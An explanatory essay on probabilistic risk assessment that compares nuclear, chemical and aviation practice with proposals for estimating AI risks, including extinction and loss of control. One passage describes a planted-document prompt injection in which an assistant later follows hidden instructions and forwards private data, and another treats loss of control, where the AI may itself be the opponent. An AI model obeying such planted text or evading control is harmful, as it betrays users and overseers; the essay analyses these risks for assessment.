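Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind companies using forecasts. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification for the probability it relies on.

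A car insurer can justify its risk estimates with records of similar drivers. Forecasters have looked for similar cases for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for the technical progress and government decisions that the future of AI depends on.

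The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past scores can't show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. This forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times too high. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two would give different forecasts for only one event in a hundred. To be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scored higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

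These figures are large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a chance below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such exaggeration undetectable. In practice their point mostly holds, because the tournament had only 172 questions, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

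Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words like "negligible". Numbers also show how a person's beliefs would respond to events. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI (extinction or a comparable disaster) at one in a million. This person sees a 1 per cent chance of a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the stated risk. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had used words.

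Hickman also suggests giving less weight to people whom AI progress keeps surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tested a related idea in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, after 38 of the questions had been resolved. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions, however, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it does not directly test Hickman's suggestion, because many of the questions concerned subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy.

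Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander commented that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident about what would increase it. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a political choice, and nuclear regulators make the opposite one by requiring applicants to show that a reactor is safe. Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of extinction, which a single estimate of that probability doesn't show.

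Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using an estimated probability of extinction alone to justify a costly ban. Their case against estimating the risk of smaller, more frequent harms is much weaker, and they accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects.

### From driverless cars to loss of control

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions. Every trip is a new trial, and companies have reported hundreds of crashes during road tests. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining risk as a failure rate. An analyst scores each driving situation 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, then averages the scores, weighting each situation by how often it arises. The paper proposes allowing cars onto the roads in large numbers once their makers have proved that the rate is below a set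 limit. Proving this is still difficult, because simulations may make a car look safer than it is, and serious crashes are so rare that most driving provides little information about them. But analysts know what they are trying to measure, and more driving gives them more evidence.

Records of cyberattacks are incomplete and estimates of the total damage are doubtful. But two risk models that give different totals can still rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing the damage. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may be more useful for decisions than an accurate total. The agreement is good evidence only if the models don't contain the same mistake. Biological attacks have few precedents and no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of cyberattack techniques, so analysts depend more on trials with novices and on expert judgement.

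Loss of control of AI has no precedents. Nobody can show that a risk model is right without comparing it with actual events, and here the model is meant to help prevent those events. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research. Research could produce better tests and records of near misses. Until then, any estimate of the probability of losing control of AI will rest almost entirely on the judgement of the person who makes it.

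| Risk | Bounded list of failures? | Failure records? | Stable design? | No intelligent opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, for comparison | Mostly | Many for parts, few for whole plants | Yes, for years at a time | Yes, if analysts exclude sabotage |
| Driverless car crashes | Partly: crashes are easy to define, road situations are endless | Yes, but few serious crashes | Partly: software updates change it | Mostly |
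| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Partly: a catalogue of known methods | Partial, and AI's role is often unclear | No | No, but many attackers average out |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | No agreed list | Very few attacks, some trials with novices | No | No |
| Loss of control of AI | No | None | No | Possibly not: the AI may be the opponent |

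## The case for combining estimates with fixed safety rules

Critics of probabilistic assessment fear that governments and companies will act on bad estimates. American nuclear regulators reduce that danger by treating an estimate as only one input to a decision. Apostolakis, who served on the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, calls such decisions "risk-informed". He wrote in 2003 that responsible organisations never make "risk-based" decisions, which are based only on the estimate. The regulators also require plants to meet deterministic safety rules, however unlikely the accidents those rules guard against.

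Apostolakis argues that PRA and the older methods find different dangers. Analysts using PRA can't quantify a plant's safety culture, and they handle design and manufacturing errors badly, so engineers still need tests to catch those errors. But engineers using the older methods had overlooked a route by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building, and the Reactor Safety Study, which used PRA, found it. Apostolakis adds that the older methods also involve probabilities, although nobody writes them down. Under those methods, a plant that follows the rules poses no "undue risk", but nobody has quantified that phrase.

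He also thinks that nobody should use a PRA in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Such reviews led to significant changes in the risk assessments for the International Space Station and the Tooele incinerator. He doubted that NASA's early estimates for the Shuttle, as low as 1 in 100,000, had ever been independently reviewed. The timing of a review also matters. The Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study came only after the results had been public for almost three years.

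### Testing a pump less often

Since 1998 the NRC has had a formal process for weighing PRA results against its rules when a plant wants to change something. The current version is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. A change should satisfy five principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the plant asks for an exemption.
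2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins between what the equipment can withstand and what it is likely to face.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The plant monitors the effects afterwards.

The numerical limits belong to the fourth principle.

| Added core damage frequency, per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total |
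| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴, the usual benchmark |
| Above 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases of radioactivity are ten times lower.

Suppose a plant tests its two backup cooling pumps every three months and wants to test them every six months instead. If idle pumps develop faults at a steady rate, doubling the interval doubles the average chance that a given pump is broken when the plant needs it, say from 0.01 to 0.02. Suppose also that 5 per cent of faults have a cause that disables both pumps.

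| Average chance that... | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults disable both pumps | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| A shared fault disables both pumps | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| **Neither pump works** | **0.0006** | **0.0014** |

The plant needs the pumps about once in ten years, and its last-resort cooling fails 3 times in 100. The change therefore adds

0.1 × 0.03 × (0.0014 − 0.0006) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶

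core damage accidents a year. That falls in the middle row, so the plant's total matters. If the total was 4 × 10⁻⁵, it rises to 4.24 × 10⁻⁵, and the change passes. Analysts who ignored shared faults would have calculated only 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ and put the change in the top row. If 2 per cent of these accidents caused a large early release, the change would add about 5 × 10⁻⁸ such releases a year, below the lowest limit of 10⁻⁷.

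The engineers then check defence in depth. The NRC lists seven considerations, including shared causes of failure, human error, the balance between preventing accidents and containing them, and too much reliance on procedures in place of equipment. Shared causes are the problem here, because a fault that disables both pumps could go unnoticed for six months. The plant could instead test the pumps alternately, one every three months, and check the second whenever the first has a fault. It would then find a shared fault as quickly as it does now, and the added risk would fall to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.

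To pass the separate test of safety margin, the pumps must still meet the engineering codes and deliver the water flow that the plant's safety analysis assumes. Testing them less often doesn't reduce their capacity, so the change passes if the codes allow a six-month interval. Finally, the plant has to monitor the pumps. It would expect to find a broken one only about once in six years, so it would need records from similar plants to notice if faults became more common.

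A different proposal could pass the numerical test but fail the others. Suppose the plant wants to replace one pump's automatic start with a manual start by an operator, and the PRA estimates the added risk at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC could still refuse, because the plant would be replacing equipment with a procedure and creating a new opportunity for human error. The low estimate would also depend on how operators behave during an accident, which PRAs model poorly.

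The NRC acknowledges that it could have written a more permissive policy, but it allows only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It also says that a plant bundling several changes should not offset a higher risk from a fairly common accident with a lower risk from earthquakes. It expects decision-makers to track the cumulative effect of changes, since a dozen that each add 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ would together add more than 10⁻⁵.

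### Five industries, and a proposal for AI

Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods in all five industries they compared.

| Industry | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plants must withstand a list of design-basis accidents | PRA covers thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | Aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point in take-off | Operators and makers rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
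| Finance | Banks undergo stress tests with fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Banks estimate the losses they are likely to exceed only rarely |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score software flaws by severity, mostly ignoring likelihood | Some firms estimate expected losses in dollars |
| Submarines | Builders must supply verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight | Analysts estimate the risk of some new technologies, such as lithium-ion batteries |

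Industries combine estimates and fixed safety rules in such different proportions that comparing them supports only a loose conclusion. At one extreme, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not use probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Severity scores do not guarantee safety, and the comparison does not show that combining estimates with rules made these industries safer.

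Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to use both estimates and fixed safety rules. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand proof that a system cannot cause them. They accept that nobody can prove this for today's AI models, because the models have no parts that can be tested separately, nobody has a complete list of possible accidents, and the models may find ways around a rule. They therefore call for more work on AI systems that engineers can prove safe. They leave policymakers to decide the balance between rules and estimates.

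Requiring a probability of zero would be stricter than the standards in aviation and nuclear power. Aviation regulators accept a catastrophic failure condition that arises once in a billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand a broken pipe rather than requiring proof that the pipe can't break. AI companies could follow less strict fixed rules like these now. For instance, a regulator might require that no single failed safeguard lets a novice get help with a biological weapon. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed a second safeguard to cover the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

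Some critics of AI companies already ask for both numbers and firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and restore its commitment to pause development, which would apply as a fixed rule once a model crossed a threshold.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI in bands

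*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to supply estimates that could be combined with fixed safety rules. Wisakanto and colleagues want decision-makers to weigh the results alongside other evidence and acceptance criteria, so the method is meant for risk-informed decisions. The fixed rules would have to come from elsewhere.

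Assessors search for hazards using the classification from the previous section, which covers a system's abilities, knowledge, access and possible effects on society and nature. They imagine one feature at a time at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as skilful deception, as well as harm from mistakes. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of features, because a system that knows about computer security is more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network.

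The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its own store of knowledge, and an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. Weeks later the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and forwards private data to the attacker.

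Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1, the result is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Assessors report only the likelihood band that contains this figure. The highest of the nine bands covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Six severity bands run from marginal harm to a global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A table converts each of the 54 combinations of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

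Assessors must record the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind each rating, and say how much the rating would change if a critical assumption were wrong. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that is still defensible. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of features.

Keeping the highest estimate guards against complacency, but showing only the worst scenario can understate the total risk. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 500 chance, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one will happen, yet the card would show the level for 1 in 500. CARMA's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project's website, partly addresses this with instructions to read the card alongside the log and a table that counts the scenarios at each level.

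The framework has had little testing. Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed it and liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, and the researchers revised it in response to their comments. The reviewers also wanted exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. The workbook that guides an assessment was an alpha version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. The researchers leave to future studies the questions of how many hazards the method catches and whether different assessors reach similar results. Its ratings are therefore not yet a sound basis for comparing two companies' models.

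### Stating how much is known

An estimated 1 in 1,000 chance that a pump will fail might come from thousands of tests, while the same estimate for losing control of an AI system might come from one person's judgement. To show this difference, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend reporting each probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak, using criteria that Flage and Aven published in 2009. They also suggest giving a range where knowledge is incomplete. A range of 25 to 50 per cent means the assessor considers the event at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

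A decision-maker can use the rating to decide whether to wait for more evidence or, in a mixed system, to rely more on fixed rules. The NRC does something similar when it asks for more detailed analysis of results close to a limit, and when it suggests stricter limits as one way to allow for risks that a PRA leaves out. The rating doesn't measure how well the analysts worked. A careful team with scarce data should rate its knowledge as weak, although its study may be better than one with plentiful data and hidden assumptions.

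A separate rating of the knowledge behind an estimate could show, for example, how doubtful SaferAI's assumption of constant defences is. Kaplan and Garrick might object that a full probability distribution already shows weak knowledge by being wide, but its width would not show how doubtful that particular assumption is. A rating of "moderate" is still vague, and a company could choose it to avoid embarrassment, so the criteria need to be public.

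Wilson and colleagues studied the fairness of AI hiring tools, not catastrophic risk. They found that only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and that three-quarters of the results they reviewed included no estimate of variability. Their proposed remedy, an AI Risk Report Card, has not been tested with its intended users.

### Whether bands hide as much as words

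Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies for sorting risks into coarse categories, but their own bands are also coarse. If an assessor rates two steps of a scenario in tenfold bands and multiplies them, the result could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, which is as wide as the gap between the two readings of Anthropic's verbal ratings in an earlier example. With three steps, the range is a thousandfold. An assessor can avoid most of this imprecision by multiplying the best estimates first, choosing a band only for the result, and keeping the estimates in the log.

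Bands also hide some improvements. If one band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a safeguard that cuts a risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 halves the expected harm without changing the rating. A company deciding whether to pay for the safeguard needs the underlying estimates.

The researchers argue that an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. That is reasonable, and bands are still more definite than verbal descriptions because accident records can show that a band is wrong.

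### When a rule and an estimate disagree

Apostolakis conceded in 2003 that no formal method existed for combining risk estimates with traditional rules, and that the process relied on the judgement of the people in charge. The NRC's 2018 guide also leaves much to judgement. It describes the lines between the numerical regions as "intentionally blurry" because the agency has discretion, and it calls the comparison of results with limits "somewhat subjective". If a plant's change exceeds a limit, the operator may argue that the calculation was too pessimistic or left out a benefit. Someone who wanted numbers to restrain expert judgement could fairly complain that the decision still depends on it.

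Their discretion is limited, though. The NRC expects a change to satisfy all five principles, so a low risk estimate does not justify losing a layer of protection. A plant must also request an exemption to depart from a regulation, and the agency wants the data, methods and criteria documented and open to public review. Fixed rules can focus on the wrong risks too, as the AEC's did when they concentrated on large pipe breaks. A PRA helps regulators find such rules, and the guide gives plants a way to challenge them.

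The NRC is stricter when a plant approves its own change. The plant must then treat the numerical limits as firm and ask the agency for approval if the estimate exceeds them. This provision may become more important. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, in June 2026 the agency endorsed an alternative method for judging changes under the rule on what plants may do without prior approval.

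An AI company that decides for itself whether to release a model is in much the same position as a nuclear plant approving its own change. By the NRC's reasoning, it should have firmer limits than a company whose regulator checks each decision. Anthropic moved away from firm limits in February 2026, when it gave up its fixed list of future safeguards. Anthropic may be right that the list was too rigid, but a nuclear plant with the same complaint would have to persuade the NRC before dropping a requirement.

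## How accurate and repeatable risk estimates have been

A risk estimate is accurate if it matches what happens, and repeatable if a second team working independently would reach much the same result. Nuclear power's accident record is the best test of accuracy. European researchers tested repeatability by having several teams assess the same chemical plant. Verbal ratings and risk matrices should have to meet the same two standards.

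### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and operators usually claim their plants do better. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry guide, says that American utilities themselves require 1 in 100,000 and that the best plants now running are estimated at about 1 in a million.

The world's reactors had run for about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025). With 417 reactors operating in July 2026 (IAEA, 2026), the total is now about 21,000.

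The number of accidents is harder to settle. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They left out experimental reactors and those that only made material for weapons. They counted the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused them all. Four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years is about one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent range from one per 13,548 to one per 1,442.

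Other people count differently. The World Nuclear Association lists only three significant accidents and leaves out Dumfries. Bringing the reactor-years up to date gives these rates:

| Accidents counted | Number | Average rate per reactor-year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
| The same, plus Dumfries | 4 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
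| The same, with each Fukushima reactor counted separately | 6 | 1 in 3,500 | Not calculated |

Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so the bottom row is the fairest average to compare with a plant's estimate. That row has no range because the usual formula for calculating one assumes that accidents are independent, and the three at Fukushima were not.

We can also start from each claimed rate and calculate how unlikely even the lowest accident count, three, would be. If accidents happen independently and λ is the number expected, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!.

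| Claimed rate per year | Accidents expected in 21,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the benchmark) | 2.1 | 35% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1.05 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.21 | 1 in 760 |
| 1 in a million | 0.021 | 1 in 660,000 |

The accident record is compatible with the benchmark and perhaps with Rasmussen's 1975 estimate, but not with an average of 1 in 100,000 for all the reactors that have ever run. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone starts out 95 per cent sure that the average is 1 in 100,000 and gives the remaining 5 per cent to a rate of 1 in 5,000. Three accidents are about 150 times as likely at the higher rate, so this person should end up 89 per cent sure of it.

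Some analysts produced high estimates. Rose and Sweeting list average results from three large American and German studies, which range from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 2,900. The highest estimate is above the observed rate.

### Whether the world record is a fair test

Defenders of PRA object that a world average is a poor guide to any particular plant. If a tenth of reactors had a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest 1 in 100,000, the average would be about 1 in 9,200, and the low estimates would still be right for nine reactors out of ten. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without a proper containment, so it is poor evidence about an American plant.

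But analysts have less data when they count only plants similar to the ones they are assessing. American power reactors have run for about 5,200 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. The chance of at least one melt in that time would have been about 40 per cent at a rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, and 5 per cent at 1 per 100,000. The record therefore favours the higher rate but does not rule out the lower one.

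Plants have also improved. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes how a 1957 fire at Windscale in England led engineers to adopt multiple barriers as a general principle, and how Three Mile Island led to realistic control-room simulators. On this view, each accident happened to a fleet of reactors that has since changed. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers have the same problem, because their customers also learn from accidents, yet they still find stable patterns in the claims.

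In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in smaller accidents and incidents, which are common enough to count. In a list compiled by Sovacool, the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A shorter list from the *Guardian* newspaper showed no clear fall after the first 500 reactor-years. Neither list is complete. Governments report incidents to the IAEA, but the reports stay public for only 12 months and the agency publishes no historical list, which Rose and Sweeting criticise. In Sovacool's data, the United States has more than three times as many accidents per reactor-year as other countries. American plants may be worse, but it seems likelier that they report more, since the larger list that Sovacool later made with Wheatley relied partly on newspaper articles in English.

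No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima, in about 6,200 reactor-years. If Rose and Sweeting's rate of one meltdown per 3,700 reactor-years still applied, the chance of going that long without one would be about one in five, so it's too early to say whether the changes made since 2011 have worked. Nobody will be able to check the lowest estimates against the operating record, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the average rate is below one accident per million reactor-years would take three million reactor-years without an accident, or about 7,000 years for today's fleet.

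### What happened at Fukushima

Wheatley and colleagues report another explanation for the gap from PRA specialists. Many studies cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant, so their results estimate only part of the risk, though people often quote them as the total.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started. Within an hour a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, which its engineers had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. Seawater flooded the generators and electrical switchgear, much of it in basements. The staff could not restore enough cooling, and the three cores largely melted in the first two or three days, according to the World Nuclear Association.

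In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, but it had not acted on the result. An analyst who considered only internal failures could have assessed every pump and valve correctly and still missed the accident.

The flood was also a common-cause failure. The reactors had several backup generators, but only one, an air-cooled machine at reactor 6, kept working. Operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. Similar but less serious failures had already happened at American plants. Devanney's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes how the Indian Point plant lost all its emergency cooling-water pumps in 1984 when the space they shared flooded. It also names four other American plants where much the same thing happened between 1982 and 1985.

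Before Fukushima, analysts usually estimated the risk of core damage for one reactor at a time, without considering the others on the site. At Fukushima, staff had three reactors failing at once. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged equipment that workers had just laid to help reactor 2, and hydrogen from reactor 3 exploded in reactor 4's building, even though reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. If three reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year and the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 1 in a trillion. If a tenth of each reactor's risk instead comes from floods that disable the whole site, the chance is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten million times higher.

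### How much the accidents cost

Core damage frequency does not measure how severe an accident is. According to the World Nuclear Association, radiation from Fukushima caused no deaths or serious injuries. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) cites at least 573 deaths from the evacuation and puts the damage at $166 billion. The Reactor Safety Study predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards, which fits Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But a measure based on early deaths would miss nearly all the harm at Fukushima.

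Wheatley and colleagues collected 216 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014, including some at uranium mills and fuel plants, and compared them by cost. About half cost $20 million or more. Accidents that costly had become much rarer since the 1960s, levelling off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or roughly one a year worldwide. But Chernobyl and Fukushima made up 84 per cent of the total cost.

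In their 2015 paper, the same researchers described losses since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, a curve on which very large losses are rare but not nearly as rare as on a bell curve. The chance that an accident costing over $20 million will cost more than $x million is

(20/x)^0.55.

For Fukushima's $166 billion loss, this gives a probability of about 0.007 per accident. With one accident a year, a loss that large has a 0.7 per cent chance of happening each year and a 50 per cent chance within about a century. The 2016 estimate, which allows for other assumptions, is a 50 per cent chance every 60 to 150 years.

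With an exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite unless the analyst assumes a maximum. If the worst possible accident is about as bad as Fukushima, the expected cost is $1.5 billion a year. If it is ten times worse, the expected cost is about $5.5 billion a year. The estimate therefore more than triples when the analyst allows for an accident of a size that has never happened.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that risk analyses underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. This is a larger underestimate than the comparison of core melts showed, but it covers a wider range of nuclear facilities and concerns the frequency of costly accidents, which most plants' PRAs never tried to predict. Wheatley and colleagues also acknowledge that their forecast is based mostly on older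 reactors and does not account for any improvements after Fukushima.

### Several teams, one ammonia store

A long accident record tests the average of many estimates, but measuring how much one estimate depends on who made it requires several teams to assess the same plant. Around 1990, the European Commission had eleven teams assess an ammonia store, and their risk estimates differed by several powers of ten. One team combined nuclear safety specialists from the inspection firm Vinçotte with safety staff from the chemical company Solvay, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

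A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries, including the British safety regulator and the Dutch research institute TNO, assessed another ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for loading lorries.

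The organisers made agreement easier than usual. All the teams had the same documents, visited the site together, and agreed on common assumptions. The organisers left human and management factors out of the detailed analysis. They also invented a denser population near the plant, because estimates diverge most at long distances, where the doses are low. The teams still differed widely on how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. For some accidents, the highest and lowest frequencies were again several powers of ten apart.

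Lauridsen and colleagues trace the differences to choices analysts make at every stage. Teams used different databases of equipment failures, different models of how a gas cloud spreads, and different assumptions about how much ammonia is lethal. National habits influenced these choices. Earlier comparisons had also found that different analysts could get significantly different results even from the same computer program.

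The error range a team gives for its estimate may not cover the differences between teams. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates, so someone who read only one team's report would have thought the answer far more certain than it was.

The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most important, even though their frequency estimates differed. But teams that used deterministic methods could reach completely different rankings. This might depend on whether a team considered frequency. The refrigerated tank held as much ammonia as 625 lorries, so someone ranking accidents by their worst consequences would put its collapse near the top, while someone who also considered frequency might rank a hose failure at the lorry station higher.

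American regulators and plant owners have disagreed by similar amounts. When inspectors find a fault at a nuclear plant, the NRC and the owner each calculate how much it increased the core damage frequency. Devanney reproduces a comparison of five faults in which the two figures always differed by more than a factor of ten, and in one case by a factor of 800. The comparison covered only faults in the NRC's two most serious categories, and selecting cases in which the NRC's estimate is high tends to exaggerate the disagreement. Devanney's conclusion that both sets of numbers are meaningless therefore goes too far.

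### Risk matrices and words like "unlikely"

Methods that avoid exact probabilities can also rank risks wrongly. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Suppose a company uses a matrix with two levels of likelihood, divided at 50 per cent, and two levels of damage, divided at $50 million. A risk is red if both are high, amber if one is, and green if neither is.

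| Risk | Chance this year | Damage | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $5 million | $3.5 million | Amber |
| B | 60% | $15 million | $9 million | Amber |
| C | 45% | $30 million | $13.5 million | Green |
| D | 35% | $40 million | $14 million | Green |

Both green risks have a higher expected loss than either amber one. If the company deals with amber risks first, it puts every pair of green and amber risks in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get half of the pairs right on average. The matrix would be even more misleading for a company that cared more about large losses.

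This problem arises when frequent accidents tend to be small and rare ones large, as is common in dangerous industries. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because many risks share a cell or colour.

A risk matrix ranks risks more reliably if every band on both axes covers a factor of ten and the risk level rises by one with each step up or to the right. If the assessor chose the right bands, two risks in neighbouring levels can be in the wrong order only when their expected losses are within a factor of ten, and risks two or more levels apart are always in the right order.

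Words without bands are harder to rank because readers disagree about what they mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65 per cent. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

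The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to prevent this by defining its terms, so that "very unlikely", for instance, means a chance below 10 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the definitions by asking volunteers to put numbers on the terms in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers' figures were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, and they varied with the volunteers' opinions about climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the term, the answers moved closer to the definition and to one another.

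An AI company that defines its verbal risk ratings as numerical ranges should print the range beside the word each time, because a definition in an appendix probably wouldn't be enough.

### Checking estimates of AI risk

Analysts can test a model of flood risk against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the events have not happened and there are few documented near misses. Cyberattacks are the most promising exception, and events in the autumn of 2026 show what a test might look like and why its result would be unclear.

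In November CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, published the same month, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is a rate of about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring.

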